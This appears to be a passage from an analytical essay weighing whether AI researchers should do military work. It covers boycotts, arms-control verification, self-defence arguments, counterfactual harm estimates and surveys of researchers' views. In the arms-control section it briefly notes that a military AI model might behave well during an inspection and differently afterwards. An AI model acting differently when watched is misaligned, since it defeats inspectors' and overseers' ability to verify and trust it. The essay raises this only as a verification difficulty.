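To support the first premise, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point out that the US Defense Department has funded AI research since the 1960s. They also cite a study of its calls for grant proposals between 2007 and 2023. In some calls for "basic research", meaning work with no particular use in view, the department still asked universities to build long-term relationships with the Pentagon or train students for defence jobs. They conclude that calling research "basic" gives scientists moral shelter while still drawing them into military plans.

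They stress that they are not assigning blame and accept that a tenured professor can refuse more easily than a foreign student. They advise people who cannot avoid military money to look for ways to "sabotage" military agendas through collective action, but do not explain whether this means open protest or secretly weakening a system. Secretly weakening a system would be very hard to defend, because a weapon or warning system with hidden faults could kill the wrong people.

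Their conclusion also depends on the unargued premise that military AI does more harm than it prevents. They say that killing a person is always a profound and irreparable harm. But a country under attack may have to either kill attackers or let its own people die, and the paper does not discuss what researchers in that country should do.

### The KAIST boycott

AI researchers have occasionally refused as a group to support military work. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened an AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He promised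 this almost at once, and the boycott ended within days.

The demand was narrow and easy to accept, and KAIST needed its foreign partners. But KAIST said it had never meant to build such weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the boycott prevented anything. The centre also stayed open and could continue other military research.

A later attempt at collective action failed. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nearly everyone present raised a hand to support a statement defending Anthropic's right to refuse certain uses. The organisers promised to poll the members, but according to Turner they never did, and no statement followed.

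Researchers who individually refuse military funding may lose grants and promotions, while colleagues who accept it do not. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) therefore proposes that universities review military grants and partnerships before accepting them, and protect staff who decline to take part. This would make refusal less risky, though a review board could just as easily approve the work.

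### The case for leading arms control

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want researchers to take on a different job. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but write in a personal capacity. In outline, they argue:

1. Arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past, above all from nuclear weapons.
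2. It works only if each side can check that the other is complying.
3. Nobody has the technical tools to check this for advanced military AI, and diplomats cannot develop them alone.
4. AI researchers must therefore take a leading role in arms control research.

They illustrate the second premise with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI model would recommend a nuclear strike. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside models, but their methods are not yet good enough to convince experts on both sides of a treaty. A model might also behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards.

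Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments work out which parts of a military system inspectors could see without learning its secrets, such as its code, training data or logs. They also want researchers to test whether limits on computing power would reduce the dangers of military AI. Such limits seem unlikely to work for small weapons, since the cheap modules that guide Ukrainian drones need little computing power. They are more promising for the large models that might be used to plan a campaign or advise a president.

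The first premise may not hold for AI. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification system, partly because the same research can serve medicine or war and is spread across many countries and companies. Software is even easier to hide. They also note that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They reply that these obstacles make the problem more urgent, which is true but does not make success more likely. Two better reasons to do the research are that it costs little compared with the weapons and that governments will need the tools ready if they ever decide to negotiate.

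A researcher could follow much of the advice in both papers by refusing to build weapons and working on verification instead. The main conflict is over funding and contact with the military. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend civilian grants and charitable foundations, which could pay for a lot of verification research. But someone eventually has to test the tools on real military systems, which only armed forces can provide.

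### The case for military work

Gregory Allen made the case for helping armed forces directly in CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), three weeks after Google said it would leave Project Maven. It can be set out like this:

1. Armed forces will adopt AI whatever researchers do, just as they adopted electricity.
2. They will make worse ethical and technical mistakes without help from the best researchers.
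3. Rivals such as Russia and China also expect to base their military power on AI.
4. AI researchers should therefore help with some military work.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, reached a similar view when Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Does AI Have a Role in Warfare?*, Ng (2022) sympathised with researchers who want nothing to do with war. But Russian drones contained American and European parts, and Ng suspected they also contained free software written by the AI community. If aggressors were using the technology anyway, Ng saw little choice but to give democracies the tools to defend themselves. Ng disclosed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded some of Ng's own early work, including research on drone helicopters. In 2025 Ng was "very glad" that Google had dropped its promise not to build weapons, according to TechCrunch's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’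 Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*.

More recent statements put more weight on rivalry between states. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that AI is reordering military power and that much depends on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence industries. A 2025 Semafor piece, "Silicon Valley should take up arms", complains that the engineers best able to build drone swarms and robots are the most reluctant to do so. This goes well beyond Allen's case for "some" military work.

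Others would take part only under certain conditions. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, want AI researchers to help set the rules and tests for weapons that use AI. They describe how a targeting model trained in forests could misidentify vehicles in a desert. They would ban AI from controlling nuclear launches and commanding human soldiers. For other weapons, an international body would develop testing standards, and each government would run the tests itself to protect its secrets. Universities would disclose their military funding, and students would do classified work only if they clearly chose to.

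### Does self-defence justify the work?

The war in Ukraine is the hardest case for AI researchers who would refuse all military work. Interceptor drones there protect people in their homes, and a researcher who makes them more accurate will probably save lives and may help to deter future attacks.

However, researchers rarely get to choose which wars their work is used in. In the war with Iran, American forces used AI to select targets as well as to warn aircrews. Ng's appeal to democracy does not settle the question, because democracies can start wars too, and even if voters help to replace a government, the next one will still have the software.

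Companies can also change direction. In *The Gravity Problem*, Mann describes joining a defence start-up to work on cybersecurity and help protect American allies, then leaving when the company began to pursue a different mission. This is one person's account, but the temptation is easy to understand, because software that recognises an incoming drone can be adapted to recognise a lorry, and the same customer may want both.

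Well-intentioned military work can also be destabilising. Software that tracks mobile missile launchers, for example, might frighten a rival into putting its missiles on high alert, even if the researcher developed it purely to protect their own country. Self-defence therefore best justifies work on tools that stop an attack already under way and are hard to use for anything else.

### Can researchers improve military AI from inside?

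Allen's second premise depends on armed forces listening to specialists. They have some reason to listen, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that militaries around the world have said they lack the expertise to keep their rules up to date. A commander should want help from a specialist who can show, for example, that a model fails in fog.

Companies are harder to persuade when the advice would limit what the customer can do, as Turner found with the oversight proposal at Google. An engineer who must approve a weapon before it enters service has much more influence than an adviser whom managers can ignore.

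Doing military work may also change a researcher's views. In a survey by Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, AI professionals whose employers had done Pentagon-funded work were more positive about it than others. They may have learned that the work was better than its reputation, or simply got used to it. Or people who already approved may have been more likely to take those jobs. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

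Before accepting a defence job, researchers can ask who has the power to stop a deployment, who sees the test results, and whether they could move to another project without losing their post. The answers matter more when the work is classified, because someone who discovers a problem usually cannot warn the public.

### What if someone else would do it?

People who refuse military work often hear that someone else will do it anyway. Even if that is true, finding a replacement may take time, and the replacement may be less careful. The choice then depends on how much delay a refusal would cause and how much safer the researcher would have made the system.

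Suppose an army plans to use a targeting system for the next five years and then retire it. With an ordinary team, the system would cause ten wrongful deaths a month, or 600 in total. A particularly careful researcher could reduce mistakes by 10 per cent. If that researcher refuses, the system enters service a month late, but the army still retires it on the same date.

| What happens | Wrongful deaths over five years |
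|---|---|
| The researcher refuses, causing a one-month delay | 590 |
| The researcher joins and reduces mistakes by 10% | 540 |
| The researcher joins, but managers ignore the advice | 600 |
| The researcher joins and reduces mistakes by 10%, but the army trusts the system more and uses it for 20% more strikes | 648 |
| A group of scarce specialists refuses, causing a one-year delay | 480 |

A careful researcher prevents 10 deaths by refusing, or 60 by joining if managers listen. Joining is therefore better on average if the chance that they listen is more than one in six. But if greater accuracy leads the army to use the system more, joining may make things worse. If the group refuses, it prevents 120 deaths, so its members would have to reduce mistakes by more than 20 per cent to do more good by joining.

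These figures leave out any lives the system saves. If it also stopped rockets that would have killed 15 people a month, a month's delay would lead to 15 deaths and prevent only ten. The figures also assume that the army would not use a less accurate weapon during the delay. A refusal can therefore do harm if the system is mostly protective or replaces something worse.

It is hard to estimate how much refusals actually delay military AI work. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that, beyond individual cases, there is little research on how much ethical concerns keep AI companies from working with the Pentagon. The Pentagon found another contractor for Project Maven after Google left. An ordinary engineer who refuses can be replaced, so one such refusal probably has little effect. That argument is probably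 a poor one when only a few people can do the work.

Some people would refuse military work even if refusing made no difference to the outcome. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job in a weapons laboratory. If George refused, a keener rival would get the job and push the research further. Williams thought that an argument based only on consequences overlooked something important, because George has a special responsibility for what he himself does. An AI researcher can reasonably feel the same way about helping to kill people. But this reason gets weaker as the number of lives the researcher could save goes up.

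### Complicity and dual use

Researchers can be connected to a weapon in different ways. One may have published an image-recognition method that an arms company later used, while another may have tuned the weapon to find people. Both are implicated in Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's sense. The term therefore helps draw attention to a connection, but it does not establish how much anyone should give up because of it. Responsibility seems greater when a researcher knows what the work is for, contributes something essential and could realistically refuse.

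Much AI research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Refusing military funding does not keep a researcher's published work out of weapons, because armed forces can read the papers too. But it may stop a defence ministry from choosing the researcher's topics or recruiting their students.

Military funding also covers work that has little to do with weapons. The Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon programme for social science, partly funded the 2021 survey that found AI researchers had low trust in armed forces. A rule against all military money would have excluded that survey. Researchers could instead ask whether the funder can restrict publication, direct the results towards a weapon or require them to take part in later military work.

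Keeping research out of weapons altogether would require limits on sharing it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* suggests licences that prohibit use for surveillance, and delaying publication while someone assesses the risks. Licences will not stop a hostile army, and delays also slow civilian science. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that as the military value of AI grows, governments will impose much tighter controls, including publication bans and limits on researchers' travel.

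### Would refusal slow an arms race?

Stanford CIS's *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* reports that when Google left Project Maven, Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control welcomed the decision because it would slow a potential arms race. Refusals could slow an arms race if they delayed weapons and made rivals feel safer. However, rivals may not notice the delay, or may use it to catch up. Researchers in authoritarian countries also risk more by refusing, so a campaign that relies on individual conscience will probably have the most effect in countries that tolerate protest.

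Public support for restraint may not last if rivals build AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, in which 39 per cent supported developing AI weapons for use in conflicts and 48 per cent opposed it. When respondents were told that other countries were developing them, support rose to 53 per cent.

AI researchers who work on defence can make the arms race worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments do not know how effective AI weapons will be, so they may overestimate them and spend heavily to avoid falling behind. Their rivals then do the same. Chatham House (2026) finds that AI companies are increasingly embedded in national defence, which can strengthen a state but may also create a powerful "tech-military complex". Companies that profit from the arms race will have a reason to exaggerate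 the threat.

One researcher refusing to do military work does little to ease the security dilemma between two countries. A reliable way for each country to check what the other is doing could ease it, and this is the best reason to take Fujimoto and Benz's proposal seriously even though a treaty is unlikely.

### What researchers themselves think

Most of the detailed evidence on researchers' views is several years old. Aiken and colleagues surveyed AI professionals at US companies between March and May 2020. Of the respondents, 38 per cent felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and under a quarter felt negative. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. Their main reasons for doing Pentagon-funded work were interesting research and the chance to do good, and their main reasons for refusing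 it were the possible uses of the technology and fear of causing harm.

The survey undermined the idea that the industry was united against the Pentagon, but only 160 of the roughly 4,000 people invited responded. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, or people who disliked the Pentagon may have ignored the invitation.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) had a better response rate, with answers from 524 of the 3,030 researchers contacted in autumn 2019. Respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to handle AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The American public had given it 1.56 in a similar survey.

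| Military use of AI | Strongly opposed to researchers working on it | Average view, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

Low trust in the military did not mean that respondents opposed everything it does. Strong opinions also do not always lead to action. In the same survey, 31 per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Only a handful of Google's researchers are known to have resigned over its 2026 agreement. The comparison is loose, because that agreement covered many uses and did not openly commit Google to building such weapons. Still, saying in a survey that they would resign is much easier for researchers than actually giving up a salary.

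A 2021 RAND survey of 1,178 software engineers found a similar pattern. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision, while the great majority were comfortable with protective uses, such as shooting down drones. Only about 1 per cent of the engineers invited to take part replied.

The largest recent survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked less about defence. It collected answers from 4,260 researchers in summer 2024. Respondents were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for health or education. Two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects, which fits poorly with the idea that only the user of a weapon is responsible for what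 it does. However, most respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and all answered before the disputes of 2026.

The public draws some of the same distinctions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones and fell as machines took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

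### Which kinds of work are easiest to justify?

The arguments apply very unevenly to the different jobs that AI researchers might do.

| Kind of work | Best reason to do it | Best reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | It has many civilian uses, and refusal does not keep published results from armies | Military funders may steer the topics and recruit students |
| Testing and safety | It can find failures before they kill anyone | A good test result may speed up the use of a harmful system |
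| Defensive systems | They protect people and support deterrence by denial | Armies may adapt them for attack |
| Decision support | It can give leaders better information and more time | Leaders may trust it too much |
| Targeting | It may reduce mistaken strikes | It contributes directly to killing and may increase the number of strikes |
| Autonomous weapons | Some attacks are too fast for people to stop | No person decides on each target, and rivals may respond in kind |
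| Verification | It can help both sides hold back | It may give false confidence or reveal military secrets |

Researchers have the strongest case for working on verification, which doesn't require them to build a weapon and addresses the arms race that makes individual refusal so ineffective. The case for independent testing is almost as strong, provided that testers can report failures to someone with the power to stop deployment. Otherwise, their work may mainly make a bad system look respectable.

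Basic research is also fairly easy to justify if researchers can publish the results and choose their own questions. Whether defensive work is justified depends more on the customer. It is easier to justify when the customer is a country facing a real threat of invasion, and when the work is on equipment, such as interceptors, that would be of limited use in starting a war.

Whether researchers should work on decision support depends on what the software does. Software that checks a missile warning against independent evidence could prevent a disaster, while software that ranks options for a strike could make one more likely. Researchers would need to know which decisions the software will inform and whether its users will have time to question it.

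Targeting work is justified only under much stricter conditions. A careful researcher might save civilians by reducing errors, but only if commanders don't respond by attacking more targets with less thought. A researcher who has no say over testing and will never learn how the army uses the system has little reason to expect to do good.

Autonomous weapons designed to kill people are the hardest to justify, especially while they remain unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. The objections to them are much weaker for a system that shoots down missiles or drones, even if no person approves each shot, because its targets are machines and the people it protects could die while it waits for approval. A researcher could therefore work on missile defence but refuse to work on weapons that choose which people to kill.
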